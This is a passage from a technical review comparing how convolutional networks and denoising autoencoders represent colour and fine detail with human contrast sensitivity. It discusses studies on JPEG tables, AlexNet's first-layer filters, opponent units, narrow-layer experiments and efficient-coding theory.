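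Li and colleagues addressed that question for JPEG's step sizes by searching for quantisation tables that would preserve a pretrained ResNet-50's accuracy better than the standard ones. None of 1,000 completely random tables beat the standard. They then drew random step sizes and sorted them so that finer patterns got larger steps. Many of these tables beat the standard by 1 to 2 percentage points of accuracy at the same degree of compression. In a statistical comparison with the standard table at quality 50, the advantage was 0.91 points on one set of photographs and 1.16 on another, even though the network had been trained on images compressed in the standard way.

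So the broad priority of coarse over fine detail suits this classifier, but the step sizes that engineers tuned for people are not the best ones for it. This partly supports a second suggestion by Xu and colleagues, that JPEG may suit networks too. Nayak and Friedland, in *Deep Layers Beware*, likewise found comparable accuracy with compressed images that took up as little as 14% of the original space. However, Ehrlich, Davis and Lim (2021), in *Analyzing and Mitigating JPEG Compression Defects in Deep Learning*, found a significant loss of performance at high compression.

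### Tasks that depend on fine detail

Naming the main object in a photograph rarely requires the finest detail, so a preference for coarse patterns may come from the task. Detail matters more for counting people in a crowd. In *Efficient High-Resolution Deep Learning*, Bakhtiarnia, Zhang and Iosifidis (2022) tested a counting network on photographs of 1,024 by 768 pixels, where it was wrong by 6.31 people on average. When they halved the width and height and retrained the network for the smaller size, the error rose by 43%. At a quarter of the width and height, it rose by 155%. They also cut the full-size photographs into 4 or 16 pieces and added up the counts, which kept the detail while giving the network inputs of the same small sizes. The error then rose by only 1% and 6%, so most of the increase from shrinking the photographs was due to lost detail.

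Wen and colleagues compared two ways of training a program to remove noise from heart scans. One version was trained to match clean images pixel by pixel, a standard they associate with human viewers. The other was trained to improve a separate network's outlines of parts of the heart. Its images looked noisier and contained more high-frequency energy than even the clean originals. In one example, the overlap between the network's outline and the correct one, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.849 with the noisier image and 0.704 with the smoother one. This result is less clear than the crowd result because the added energy may be anatomical detail, or it may be a pattern that happens to improve this particular network's outlines.

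The strongest evidence against a fixed, human-like preference comes from detectors of AI-generated pictures. In *Fake or JPEG?*, Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024) studied a ResNet-50, the same design that Xu and colleagues used. It was trained on real photographs from ImageNet, which were JPEGs, and generated pictures, which were uncompressed. Training had made compression count as evidence that a picture was real. The network correctly classified 80.45% of real, uncompressed portraits that were new to it, and this rose to 94.84% after JPEG compression at quality 95 and to 100% at quality 60.

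According to Ehrlich, compression at quality 96 would not noticeably affect an image, yet the detector responded strongly to quality 95. JPEG leaves traces at several frequencies, so the experiment does not isolate the finest patterns. But it shows that training can make a convolutional network highly sensitive to differences that people can barely see, if those differences help with the task. In people, training cannot remove the limits that the eye's optics and the spacing of the cones place on seeing the finest patterns.

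### Experiments that would separate the explanations

To find out what compression contributes, one could start from large originals, shrink them as Li and colleagues did, and keep only those that fill 448 pixels without enlargement. A second copy would have its chroma resolution halved and then scaled back up, as in ordinary JPEG files. If the gate opens more fine chroma channels for the first copy than for the second, the file format accounts for part of the preference. The network would need to be trained several times on each copy, from different random starts, because a channel that is open in one run and closed in the next is probably interchangeable with another.

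Two checks can test whether differences in energy between channels explain the heat map. The simpler one is to rank the 192 channels by their variance in the photographs, without using a network, and see how well this ranking predicts the heat map. If it predicts the map almost perfectly, the network adds little to the explanation. The more thorough check is to filter the photographs so that all channels have equal energy, then add the same amount of noise to each. The original rescaling did not achieve this, because it amplified a weak channel's noise along with its signal. If the network still preferred coarse patterns under these conditions, the preference would have to come from what those patterns reveal about objects or from the network's design.

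The colour axes can also be changed. Y, Cb and Cr separate brightness from colour in advance, so a gate that opens and closes whole channels can only select along those lines. One could rotate the axes so that each new signal mixes brightness and colour in equal parts, or use red, green and blue. In most photographs, the red, green and blue signals have similar outlines. If redundancy drives the selection, the gate should keep the fine channels of one primary colour and close most of those of the other two, which would not show that the network was insensitive to those two colours. The choice of axes can affect training even when the information stays the same. With ordinary pixel input, Xu and colleagues' network scored 75.23% on Y, Cb and Cr, against 75.78% on red, green and blue.

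The most direct test of a shared limit would be to change the task so that the correct label depends only on a fine pattern in Cb, with luma and coarse colour identical for all classes. If the network selected the fine Cb channels and learned the labels, this would show that its usual neglect of fine colour reflects what the labels normally require. People would fail the same task once the pattern became too fine for their eyes to resolve, however much they practised.

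## First-layer filters that split colour from brightness

Xu and colleagues gave their network luma and chroma as separate signals, so its gate could only choose between them. Many networks that receive ordinary red, green and blue pixels learn a similar division during training. The best-known example is AlexNet, whose win in a 2012 image-recognition contest made convolutional networks popular. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes the network, whose first layer has 96 filters of 11 by 11 pixels. After training on ImageNet photographs, some filters were grey edges and stripes, many of them fine, and others were coarse coloured blobs.

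AlexNet was too large for one graphics processor, so its developers divided it between two. Each processor held 48 of the first-layer filters, and the two halves exchanged no information until the third convolutional layer. Most of the grey filters ended up on one processor and most of the coloured ones on the other. This happened in every training run, although which processor held the coloured filters varied between runs.

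The filters resemble the human sensitivity curves in that they pick up fine detail in brightness but only coarse patterns in colour. In a photograph 224 pixels wide, a filter with grey stripes that repeat every 4 pixels responds best to 56 cycles per image. A filter with a single coloured blob 11 pixels wide responds mainly to patterns coarser than about 10 cycles per image. But a picture of the filters doesn't measure sensitivity, because it doesn't show how strongly photographs drive each filter or what the later layers do with its output.

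### How much colour a filter contains

In place of judging filters by eye, one can calculate how much of a filter's weight goes to colour. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *A Kernel-Aware Regularization Model for Chromatic-Robust Detection*, introduced a measure called ColorScore for YOLO, a family of fast object detectors. At each position (i, j), a filter has three weights, for red, green and blue, which form a vector v(i,j). The vector u = (1, 1, 1)/√3 stands for an equal change in all three colours, which is a change in brightness. The calculation splits each v into a part along u and a remainder, then adds up the squares over all positions:

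E_L = Σ (u · v)²

E_C = Σ |v − (u · v)u|²

ColorScore = E_C / (E_L + E_C)

Here are three small filters with two positions each:

| Filter | Weights at the two positions | E_L | E_C | ColorScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey edge | (1, 1, 1) and (−1, −1, −1) | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Red-green blob | (1, −1, 0) and (1, −1, 0) | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Red blob | (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 0) | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.67 |

An untrained filter with independent random weights also scores 0.67 on average, because colour accounts for two of the three directions in colour space and brightness for one. The YOLO detectors have 32 first-layer filters, and in the trained versions their scores add up to about 15, or 0.47 per filter. Training has therefore made the average filter greyer than chance. It has also spread the scores out. In one detector, YOLO26s, ten filters score above 0.9 and the other 22 average roughly 0.25. In a random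 set of 32 filters of the same size, fewer than one would score above 0.9 on average.

In a grey photograph, red, green and blue are equal everywhere, so a filter whose red, green and blue weights cancel gives no output. When Wang and colleagues retrained the detectors on grey photographs, the variance of the output fell by orders of magnitude in the channels with high ColorScores. They also retrained detectors on colour photographs with a penalty that pushed the total ColorScore from about 15 towards 3. Detection in colour photographs hardly changed, and they could not say exactly why.

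One possible reason is that a network can recover colour from filters that look grey. For example, two filters with the weights (1.2, 0.8, 1) and (0.8, 1.2, 1) each have a ColorScore of only 0.03. If a later layer subtracts the second from the first, the result is (0.4, −0.4, 0), a pure red-green signal. The retina does something similar with its L and M cones. A network without the visible split in AlexNet's first layer may therefore use colour just as well.

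### Colour-tuned and colour-opponent units

Beyond the first layer, weights no longer correspond to red, green and blue, so researchers must study what activates each unit. Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity*, did this for VGG-M, a network with five convolutional layers. For each unit, they averaged up to 100 of the image patches that activated it most. They measured the angle between the grey axis and the main direction of colour variation in this average patch. They used this angle to calculate an index that runs from 0 for a grey patch to 1 for variation at right angles to grey.

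They also tested how much the network relied on colour. Its top-1 error was 27.50% on colour photographs and 51.12% on grey versions of the same photographs. But the network was trained on colour photographs, so the grey ones were unfamiliar as well as less informative. The increase shows that this network depended on colour, but not that the task requires it.

Colour matters most in the early layers on at least two measures. Rafegas and Vanrell's *Color spaces emerging from deep convolutional networks* (2016) found that the colour selectivity of units decreased with depth. Engilberge, Collins and Süsstrunk's *Color Representation in Deep Neural Networks* identified colour-sensitive units by how much their average activation changed when colour was removed, and also found the highest sensitivity in the early layers.

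Several groups also describe early units as opponent, a term from physiology. A colour-opponent cell's activity rises above its resting level for some colours, such as red, and falls below it for others, such as green. Single-opponent cells respond well to large areas of one colour, while double-opponent cells respond to coloured patterns but only weakly to an even field of colour. Rafegas and Vanrell (2017), in *Color Representation in CNNs*, likened opponent colour coding in the early layers to V1, the first visual area of the cortex. Kobayashi and Shouno (2020), in *Interpretation of ResNet by Visualization of Preferred Stimulus in Receptive Fields*, reported double-opponent units in a ResNet. Flachot and Gegenfurtner (2021), in *Color for object recognition*, searched 1.2 million images for the patches that most strongly activated units in AlexNet and two deeper networks, VGG-16 and VGG-19.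 In his thesis, *On the Color Vision of Deep Neural Networks*, Flachot (2022) counts single- and double-opponent units among the similarities with primates, but he also reports that hue tuning progresses through the layers in the opposite direction from that in primates.

Harris, Mihai and Hare (2020) point out in *How Convolutional Neural Network Architecture Biases Learned Opponency and Colour Tuning* that strong activation alone cannot establish opponency. Rafegas and Vanrell had called a unit double-opponent if it responded most strongly to two roughly opposite hues, such as red and cyan. But a unit that responds strongly to both may not distinguish between them. Establishing opponency also requires finding the colours that inhibit the unit.

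### What the photographs contribute

The colour channels in a photograph are highly correlated, because a brightly lit surface usually raises red, green and blue together. Suppose each channel has a variance of 1 and every pair has a correlation of 0.95. Principal component analysis finds perpendicular directions that capture as much of the variance as possible. The first is brightness, the equal mixture (1, 1, 1)/√3, with a variance of (3 × 1 + 6 × 0.95)/3 = 2.9. The red-green direction (1, −1, 0)/√2 has a variance of (2 − 2 × 0.95)/2 = 0.05, as does the blue-yellow direction (1, 1, −2)/√6. Brightness therefore has 58 times the variance of either colour direction.

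Because of this, a filter's ColorScore, which describes its weights, can overstate how much colour contributes to its output. The red blob in the table above scores 0.67, but over an evenly coloured area brightness would account for about 97% of the variance in its output. A filter needs a score of about 0.98 for colour to account for half. To get a usable colour signal from such images, a network has to cancel brightness almost exactly, which may be why so many trained filters score close to 1.

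The same ratio can explain why the coloured filters are coarse. In photographs, power falls roughly with the square of spatial frequency. If this holds for both brightness and colour, colour at any frequency is as weak as brightness at a frequency √58, or 7.6, times higher. Noise that hides brightness patterns finer than 76 cycles per image would then hide colour patterns finer than 10. The correlation of 0.95 is only an example, and the calculation assumes equal noise in all channels. Still, a system that made the best use of such images would extract fine detail mainly from brightness.

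With equal correlations, any two perpendicular colour directions do equally well, so the example cannot explain a preference for particular hues. Unequal correlations can explain such a preference. For example, if red and blue correlate at 0.92 and green correlates with each at 0.97, the colour axes become red minus blue, with variance 0.08, and roughly green minus the average of red and blue, with variance 0.013.

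Ruderman, Cronin and Chiao (1998), in *Statistics of Cone Responses to Natural Images*, applied this method to natural scenes with the light spectrum recorded at every pixel. They calculated the responses of the L, M and S cones and took logarithms. In order of decreasing variance, the principal axes were close to L + M + S, L + M − 2S and L − M, which are roughly brightness, blue-yellow and red-green. The analysis used only the scenes and the cones' sensitivities, without any nervous system or trained network.

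Principal components of image patches tend to be waves that extend across the whole patch, unlike the compact edges in AlexNet. Independent component analysis, which looks for filters whose outputs are statistically independent and not just uncorrelated, gives a closer match. Harris and colleagues report that Wang, Cottrell and Kanan (2015) applied it to colour photographs and obtained oriented edges in dark-light, yellow-blue and red-green. The method has a single linear layer and learns without object labels. AlexNet's filters are therefore poor evidence that deep networks share anything specific with the brain, since a much simpler method finds similar ones in the same kind of data.

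AlexNet's training may also have exaggerated the split. To make the training photographs more varied, the team randomly shifted each one's colours along the principal components of ImageNet's pixel values, in proportion to each component's variance. With the variances in the first example, the typical shift in brightness would be 58 times as large as the shift in colour. Each shift is uniform across the photograph, so it has no effect on a grey edge filter, whose positive and negative weights cancel. It would disturb a grey blob filter a great deal and a red-green blob filter very little. The shifts therefore favoured the combination of grey edges and coloured blobs that the network learned. Retraining AlexNet without them would show how much they mattered.

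### What happens when a layer is narrowed

Researchers can separate the effects of the photographs, the task and the network's design by changing one and keeping the others fixed. Inspecting trained filters isn't enough, because all three were present when the filters formed. In *A Unified Theory of Early Visual Representations from Retina to Cortex*, Lindsey, Ocko and colleagues (2019) varied the number of channels in an early layer, which they likened to the limited number of fibres in the optic nerve.

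Their networks had two convolutional layers representing the retina and up to four more representing the brain, followed by a classifier. Each convolutional layer had 32 channels, except the second retinal layer, where the number varied. The team trained the networks to classify greyscale versions of the images in CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes. They trained ten networks of each design from different random starts. To find the pattern that a channel responded to, they calculated how a small change to each pixel of a blank image would affect the channel's activity.

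Most of the second layer's receptive fields were oriented, like edges and stripes, when the layer had 32 channels. When it had four, two or one, they had the round centre-surround form of retinal ganglion cells, and oriented fields appeared one layer later, as they do in the brain. This is plausibly because a layer with many channels can use a different one for each orientation, whereas a single channel has to pass on edges in every direction, and a round filter favours none of them.

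To test whether the second layer changed because it had fewer kinds of filter or because it had fewer units in total, Lindsey and colleagues let every unit learn its own weights and limited only the number of units. Centre-surround fields still emerged, in two groups, one for light centres and one for dark. When the team instead left the layer wide and added noise to the images and a penalty on activity, the fields stayed oriented. The main result held in every design except the one with no convolutional layers after the retina, where the shapes varied from run to run.

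Harris, Mihai and Hare (2019), in *Spatial and Colour Opponency in Anatomically Constrained Deep Networks*, repeated the experiment with colour photographs, and their 2020 paper extended it to 2,490 trained networks. They showed each cell uniformly coloured images covering all hues, and used its response to a black image as a baseline. They classed a cell as colour-opponent if some hues raised its response above this baseline and others lowered it below. They used grey gratings in the same way to identify spatially opponent cells.

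As the second layer became narrower, the share of colour-opponent cells in it rose, and it approached 100% with a single channel. In the next layer, the share fell. In wide networks, the layers had similar shares. Changing the training images gave these results for the second layer:

| Training images | Colour-opponent cells | Spatially opponent cells |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 in colour | Nearly all in the narrowest networks | The vast majority in narrow networks |
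| CIFAR-10, red, green and blue shuffled at random | Most disappeared | Remained |
| CIFAR-10, cut into squares and rearranged | Somewhat fewer | Somewhat fewer |
| Photographs of house numbers | Far fewer, with a slight rise in narrow networks | Common, with a rise in narrow networks |
| ImageNet at 128 by 128 pixels | Increased only in the narrowest networks | Increased only in the narrowest networks |

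The shuffled images are the most informative case because they test whether covariance alone explains opponent cells. Shuffling the three channels at random makes all the average correlations between them equal, as in the first example above, so brightness still has far more variance than colour. Opponent cells nevertheless disappeared, presumably because a frog that is green in one image and magenta in the next cannot be recognised by its colour. This suggests that the difference in variance is not enough to produce them. The result for house numbers fits this, since colour rarely helps in reading a digit. Covariance explains why separating colour from brightness is efficient, but a network trained to classify seems to develop opponent cells only if colour helps with its task.

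Harris and colleagues also tested untrained networks and found no opponent cells, but this baseline is less informative than the shuffled images. Cells in these networks replace negative sums with zero. If the constant that each filter adds to its sum starts at zero, as is common, an untrained cell's response to black is zero and cannot go lower, so the test could never count the cell as inhibited, whatever its weights. Most untrained filters would be opponent if judged by their weights alone, because the total weights for red, green and blue have the same sign in only a quarter of random filters. In another control, the team drew random weights with the same mean and variance as trained ones. Some opponent cells appeared, but they were not concentrated in one layer.

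The test also has no minimum response size. A filter with total weights of 1 for red, 1 for green and −0.01 for blue would count as opponent, although blue barely inhibits it and its ColorScore could be as low as 0.34. A share of nearly 100% therefore means that almost every cell crosses its baseline, but many of those cells could carry only a weak colour signal.

### What the narrow-layer experiments leave open

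The networks' colour axes resemble human ones less than they first appeared to. In 2019, Harris and colleagues described the most common opponency as red-green and considered it a good match with biology. Their larger study found that the main axis was green-magenta and that most opponent cells in narrow networks preferred the extremes of the RGB format. Opponent cells between the primate retina and the cortex have colour axes set by the cones instead. In the example with unequal correlations, green-magenta was the colour axis with the least variance, so variance alone may not explain the networks' preference for it.

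The team rotated every hue in the training images by 90 degrees to separate the influence of the pixel format from that of the photographs. A smaller group of cells, which had preferred orange-red, now preferred green, exactly 90 degrees away. The most common preferences moved only to the nearest RGB extremes. Both the photographs and the pixel format therefore shape which colours the cells prefer, and the human eye has no equivalent of the pixel format.

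The comparison with the optic nerve is also loose. In the retina, light-sensitive cells feed a much smaller number of nerve fibres, but the network's narrowest layer doesn't always compress the image. With one channel, it outputs one number per pixel, or 1,024 for a CIFAR-10 image. A grey image contains the same number of values, so for grey images the layer is narrow only compared with the layers around it. A colour image contains 3,072 values, so one channel reduces it to a third, but four channels output 4,096, more than the image contains.

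Other constraints can also produce centre-surround fields. Lindsey and colleagues cite earlier models that did so by limiting the total number of connections, or by combining noise with a penalty on activity. They could not reproduce the second result themselves, which shows that it depends on the rest of the model. A narrow layer is therefore enough to produce centre-surround fields in these networks, but this does not establish that the fields evolved for that reason. A narrow layer is also not needed to separate colour from brightness, since AlexNet did so in a first layer with 96 channels.

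First-layer filters also depend on the network's depth. In *Computational evidence for an inverse relationship between retinal and brain complexity*, Slapik (2025) trained small networks with two to five layers on colour CIFAR-10, always with six filters in the first layer. The two-layer networks learned more specialised filters, including one that responded to a red square on a blue background and responded more strongly to aeroplanes than to birds. The deeper networks learned more general filters, and more of the processing took place in later layers. All the networks were trained on the same photographs for the same task, so first-layer filters cannot simply reflect image statistics. However, the deeper networks were also about 5 percentage points more accurate, so the networks differed in more than depth.

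It is also unclear how much the opponent format itself helps a network. In *Improved Robustness from Biologically Inspired Sparse Contrast Representations*, Stracke, Nimmermann and colleagues (2025) built a fixed first stage that converted street photographs to black-white, red-green and blue-yellow signals and subtracted blurred copies to bring out local contrast. Networks trained on ordinary street scenes with this stage did better on night scenes than networks without it. But so did networks whose first stage extracted contrast from plain red, green and blue, or from brightness alone, so the improvement seems to come mostly from the local contrast.

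Harris and colleagues use "double-opponent" more broadly than usual in the narrow-layer experiments. They apply it to any cell that passes both the test with uniform colours and the test with grey gratings, even if the cell responds strongly to a uniform field of colour. A midget ganglion cell of the retina, which is single-opponent, could pass both tests because it responds to broad areas of red or green and has a centre and surround for brightness. Testing cells with red-green gratings of increasing fineness would distinguish the two types. A single-opponent cell should respond best to the coarsest gratings, where human colour sensitivity is also highest, while a double-opponent cell should respond best to gratings of intermediate fineness.

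## Autoencoders trained to clean up the retinal image

A network could also gain human-like sensitivity from a simpler task than recognising objects. According to an older theory, the eye has to send information about a scene to the brain despite noise, and the filter that does this most efficiently resembles the human sensitivity curves. Atick and Redlich worked this out for luminance in *What Does the Retina Know About Natural Scenes?* (1992), and Atick, Li and Redlich did so for colour in *Understanding Retinal Color Coding from First Principles* (1992). In *Contrast Sensitivity Functions in Autoencoders* (2022), Li, Gomez-Villa and colleagues trained networks to remove blur and noise from simulated retinal images. Some of the networks developed human-like curves, but those that restored the images best did not have the most human-like ones.

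### How noise shapes the best filter

Atick (1992) sets out the derivation in *Could information theory provide an ecological theory of sensory processing?* In natural scenes, a component with twice the spatial frequency has about half the amplitude. Neighbouring points therefore tend to have similar brightness, and a nerve fibre that signalled the brightness of one point would mostly repeat its neighbours' signals. A filter can remove this repetition by multiplying each component by its frequency, which makes all components equally strong. This step, called whitening, boosts fine detail and weakens broad gradients, much as lateral inhibition does.

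Whitening alone would fail in a real eye. Photons arrive at random, which creates noise that is about equally strong at all frequencies. In the finest patterns the signal is weaker than this noise, so boosting them would mostly boost noise. Before whitening, Atick therefore applied another filter that passes components stronger than the noise and weakens the rest.

Let s be the amplitude of a component divided by the amplitude of the noise. If we leave out the eye's blur and set the remaining constants to 1, the noise filter multiplies the component by s/√(s² + 1), and whitening then divides the result by √(s² + 1). The overall gain, the factor by which the two steps multiply the component, is

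gain = s / (s² + 1)

When s is 10, the noise filter barely changes the component and whitening divides it by about 10, so the gain is 0.10. When s is 0.1, the noise filter cuts the component to a tenth and whitening barely changes it, so the gain is again 0.10. The gain reaches its maximum of 0.5 when signal and noise are equal.

Colour signals are weaker than brightness signals because the sensitivities of the L and M cones overlap. In this example, brightness is 10 times as strong as the noise at a frequency of 1, and colour is only as strong as the noise:

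| Frequency (arbitrary units) | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain for brightness | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| Gain for colour | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

The same rule therefore produces a band-pass curve for brightness and a low-pass curve for colour. Colour also has higher gain than brightness for coarse patterns, as human red-green sensitivity does when measured in cone contrast. The colour curve is low-pass only over the range in the table, and would also fall at frequencies below 1, where colour becomes stronger than the noise.

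Atick's own colour example depends on r, the correlation between the L and M cone signals. Colour has (1 − r)/(1 + r) times the power of brightness, or about a twelfth when r is 0.85. With that value, the predicted curves qualitatively match Mullen's measurements of human vision. For goldfish, whose cone types overlap less, Atick used an r of 0.2, and the colour and brightness curves were both band-pass. This difference also fits the animals' retinas, since goldfish have double-opponent cells and primates have single-opponent ones. However, he had few measurements of the correlations in natural scenes, so both values of r are only illustrative.

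The prediction for dim light is a better test because it doesn't require a value for r. As light fades, photon noise grows relative to the signal, so the luminance curve should change from band-pass to low-pass. Atick and Redlich compared a family of predicted curves with human measurements at different light levels. Atick describes the agreement as very reasonable, given that the model's constants were the same at every level. *Retinal processing of natural scenes* (2025), a review, still calls this approach useful and successful but notes that such models have not fully accounted for the diversity of retinal cells.

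### Training networks on degraded photographs

Atick's filters are linear, so doubling the contrast of the input doubles the output. Li and colleagues tested whether more flexible systems with a similar goal would also develop human-like curves. They used autoencoders, networks that take in an image and return an image of the same kind.

The team converted ImageNet photographs of 128 by 128 pixels into L, M and S cone signals. They blurred these signals with a model of the eye's optics and added noise, whose strength they had estimated with a detailed simulation of the retina. They then trained each network to minimise the squared difference between its output and the clean cone signals. This goal is related to Atick's, which was to preserve information, but the two are equivalent only if the remaining errors have a Gaussian distribution.

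The networks had two, four, six or eight layers. Each layer had eight channels, except the last, which had three for the restored cone signals. For comparison, the team also calculated the best linear solution, the single matrix that most closely recovers the clean images from the degraded ones.

To measure a network's CSF, Li and colleagues fed it gratings that had gone through the same blur and noise as the photographs. They defined the CSF as a ratio of standard deviations:

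CSF(f) = σ(output) / σ(original grating of frequency f)

Suppose a grating rises and falls by 10 units around its mean. The standard deviation (σ) of a sine wave is its amplitude divided by √2, so the grating's σ is 7.07. If the output rises and falls by 6 units, its σ is 4.24 and the ratio of output σ to input σ is 0.6.

The ratio is also an eigenvalue of the Jacobian of the combined eye and network, a table that lists how much each output value changes when each input value changes slightly. At a uniform grey image, a convolutional network treats every position alike, apart from the borders, so a faint grating comes out as a grating of the same frequency, only weaker or stronger. The grating is therefore an eigenvector of the Jacobian, and the factor that scales it, 0.6 in this example, is its eigenvalue. Instead of calculating this Jacobian, Li and colleagues used the simpler method of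 fitting one matrix to each network's responses to photographs. They found that the matrix's eigenvectors were waves that varied in brightness, red-green or blue-yellow.

A drawback of this definition is that any noise left in the output adds to its standard deviation. If the leftover noise in the example has a standard deviation of 3, the ratio rises from 0.6 to √(4.24² + 3²)/7.07, or 0.73. For a grating ten times fainter, the ratio would be above 4, nearly all of it noise. The team therefore used contrasts from 0.07 to 0.6, all well above the lowest human threshold of about 0.005.

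The other drawback is that gain differs from detectability. If a network doubled both a pattern and the noise around it, the gain would double, but the pattern would be no easier to detect. Gain is a good stand-in for sensitivity only if the noise that limits detection enters after the network and is equally strong at all frequencies.

### Which tasks produced human-like curves

Before comparing a network with people, Li and colleagues scaled its three curves by one common factor in height and another in frequency, choosing the factors that best fitted the human curves. A match in peak position is therefore not evidence that the network resembles people. The comparison tests only the shapes of the curves and their relative heights and widths. The team measured the remaining mismatch as a root-mean-square error, which the table gives as a percentage of the maximum human sensitivity.

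| Task | Network | Mismatch with human curves |
|---|---|---|
| Remove blur and noise | 2 layers | 11% |
| Remove blur, noise and a bluish or reddish cast | 2 layers | 12–13% |
| Remove only the colour cast | 2 layers | 16–19% |
| Reproduce a clean image | 4 layers | 18% |
| Reproduce a clean image through a bottleneck | various | 13–19% |
| Remove blur and noise through a bottleneck | various | 11–15% |

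Networks that removed blur and noise generally had a band-pass curve for luminance and narrower, low-pass curves for colour. Removing a colour cast did not produce this difference, because a change in lighting affects coarse and fine patterns alike. Networks that copied a clean image without a bottleneck (a layer with fewer channels or lower resolution, which forces the network to discard information) had wide curves that were the same for luminance and colour. Training the same four-layer design to remove blur and noise reduced its mismatch from 18% to 12%. Since the design and the photographs were the same, the change of task must have caused the reduction.

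The 11% mismatch needs careful interpretation because even the clearly non-human networks scored only 16 to 19%. One network that copied clean images through a bottleneck scored 13%, the same as a network trained to remove blur, noise and a reddish cast. The team therefore also judged resemblance by the shapes of the plotted curves.

Part of the networks' resemblance to human vision comes from how they were tested. Li and colleagues tested the networks that removed only a colour cast with clean gratings, then with gratings that had passed through a simulated human eye. The simulated eye reduced the mismatch with human sensitivity from 18% to 16% for the bluish cast and from 21% to 19% for the reddish one, although the networks were unchanged.

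A recent method for measuring how different two images look has the same complication. Saini, Adsumilli and Bovik (2026), in *JLD*, used the Jacobian of a pretrained encoder to find which changes in its early features most affect its output. Around one test photograph, their measure tolerated 2.33 times as much colour change as blur, which they consider consistent with human vision. But their method first blurs the chroma signals with a Gaussian two pixels wide to imitate human vision. A colour pattern that repeats every four pixels loses more than 99% of its contrast before it reaches the encoder, so the tolerance does not come from the encoder alone.

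Even the best autoencoders differed from people. Their luminance sensitivity fell less at low frequencies, and their blue-yellow curve was always higher than their red-green curve, the reverse of the human data they were compared with. The size of the mismatch also depends on how contrast is measured. The human colour data, which are Mullen's, use component contrast. Converting them to cone contrast would raise the human red-green curve and probably make the fit worse.

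Training on frames from *The Pink Panther Show* gave about the same curves as training on photographs. This is surprising if the curves reflect the statistics of natural scenes, since the cartoons have large areas of flat colour. The cartoons may still share the statistics that matter for this task, because sharp outlines also produce components whose amplitude is inversely proportional to frequency. Or the blur and noise could shape the curves more than the scenes do.

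### Better restoration, less human curves

Deeper networks were better at removing blur and noise, but their curves were less human. These are the results for networks that set negative values to zero between layers:

| Network | Error in the restored image | Mismatch with human curves |
|---|---|---|
| None (degraded image) | 15.5 | – |
| Best linear solution | 13.1 | 11% |
| 2 layers | 10.8 | 11% |
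| 4 layers | 9.1 | 13% |
| 6 layers | 8.5 | 15% |
| 8 layers | 8.7 | 14% |

Networks with a smoother nonlinear step, the sigmoid, showed a similar trend. Four-layer and eight-layer versions restored images equally well, with an error of 8.9, but the mismatch was 12% for four layers and 14% for eight. The team found the same order in networks trained on film clips and tested with moving gratings, where the mismatch rose from 17% for the linear solution to 22% for the deepest networks.

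The trend probably isn't due to chance differences between training runs. Li and colleagues retrained two of the designs 20 times each from different random starts. The six-layer sigmoid network always had a flat red-green curve that was much too low, while the two-layer network consistently came closer to the human curves. They trained most of the other networks only once, so small differences between those networks mean little.

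The deeper networks mainly went wrong by weakening red-green patterns, and some of their restored pictures looked washed out. Li and colleagues suggest that flexible networks concentrate on brightness detail because colour contributes so little to the total error. In the earlier example of correlated colour channels, red-green accounted for 0.05 of a total variance of 3, so losing it completely would add less than 2% of that variance to a network's squared error. This doesn't explain why deeper networks lose more colour. An eight-layer network should be able to do anything a two-layer one can, so the cause may lie in how training finds a solution.

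Better restoration also need not produce more human-like curves for a more basic reason. A perfect network would return every grating at its original contrast, so its ratio would be 1 at all frequencies for both luminance and colour, unlike human sensitivity. The fall at high frequencies shows which details the network could not recover from the blur and noise.

The linear solution matched the human curves as well as the best nonlinear network did, so the match doesn't depend on deep learning. Unlike the linear solution, the two-layer networks had a gain that fell as contrast rose, so their responses levelled off at high contrast, as human responses do. In deeper networks, the response often grew in proportion to contrast or faster.

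### What the goal can explain

Even if networks trained for a task develop human-like curves, human vision did not necessarily evolve for that task. Autoencoders with the same goal, training images and restoration error had different curves, so the goal alone cannot explain the human ones. Li and colleagues therefore limit their conclusion to combinations of goal and architecture.

Shallow networks may be the right comparison because the path from the eye to the cortex has few stages. But this makes the number of layers part of the explanation, so that number would need independent support from anatomy. If researchers instead choose the depth that gives the best fit, the fit is no longer evidence for the goal.

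The training goal may also be wrong. Squared error in cone signals gives colour very little weight, whereas an animal looking for ripe fruit may need colour more than fine brightness detail. Li and colleagues suggest that recognition tasks might preserve colour better. Retraining the deep networks with a heavier penalty for colour errors would test whether the goal is at fault. If their red-green curves recovered, the problem would be the error measure rather than the networks' depth.

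The team also limits the work to early vision, roughly from the retina to the relay station that passes retinal signals to the cortex. They tested small networks and only a few kinds of bottleneck, and they do not suggest that the brain learns the way these networks do. For future work, they recommend more realistic designs, such as networks in which each unit's response falls when its neighbours are active.

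### Patterns well above threshold

A further objection, from Cai, Yin and colleagues (2025) in *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics of the human*, is that studies like this one wrongly assume that the human CSF describes clearly visible patterns as well as barely visible ones. They cite a 1975 experiment in which Georgeson and Sullivan asked people to adjust the contrast of one grating until it appeared to match that of a grating with a different frequency. At low contrasts, the settings followed the CSF. At high contrasts, people set the two gratings to nearly the same physical contrast, an effect known as contrast constancy.

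Suppose a person's contrast threshold is 0.005 for a medium grating and 0.05 for a fine one. If the CSF determined how strong visible patterns look, the fine grating at a contrast of 0.5 would match the medium one at 0.05. With contrast constancy, the fine grating matches the medium one at about 0.5. Contrast constancy is useful because it helps an object look the same when its spatial frequencies change with distance.

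The objection matters here because Li and colleagues tested their networks at contrasts of up to 0.6 and compared the results with human thresholds. At such high contrasts, a network that responded like a person would have a nearly flat curve. The linear solution's curve cannot flatten as contrast rises, because its gain is the same at every contrast. The two-layer networks' curves could flatten, but only if rising contrast reduced their gain most at the frequencies where it was highest. Li and colleagues point out that the CSF is useful well beyond threshold, for example in image engineering. That supports using it as an approximate guide to which details matter, but not as a measure of how strong visible patterns look.

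Cai and colleagues also criticise the study for relying on a classifier trained to compare contrasts. That criticism does not apply to the autoencoders, because Li and colleagues calculated sensitivity directly from the output images.

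## Contrast tests on pretrained networks with three different readouts

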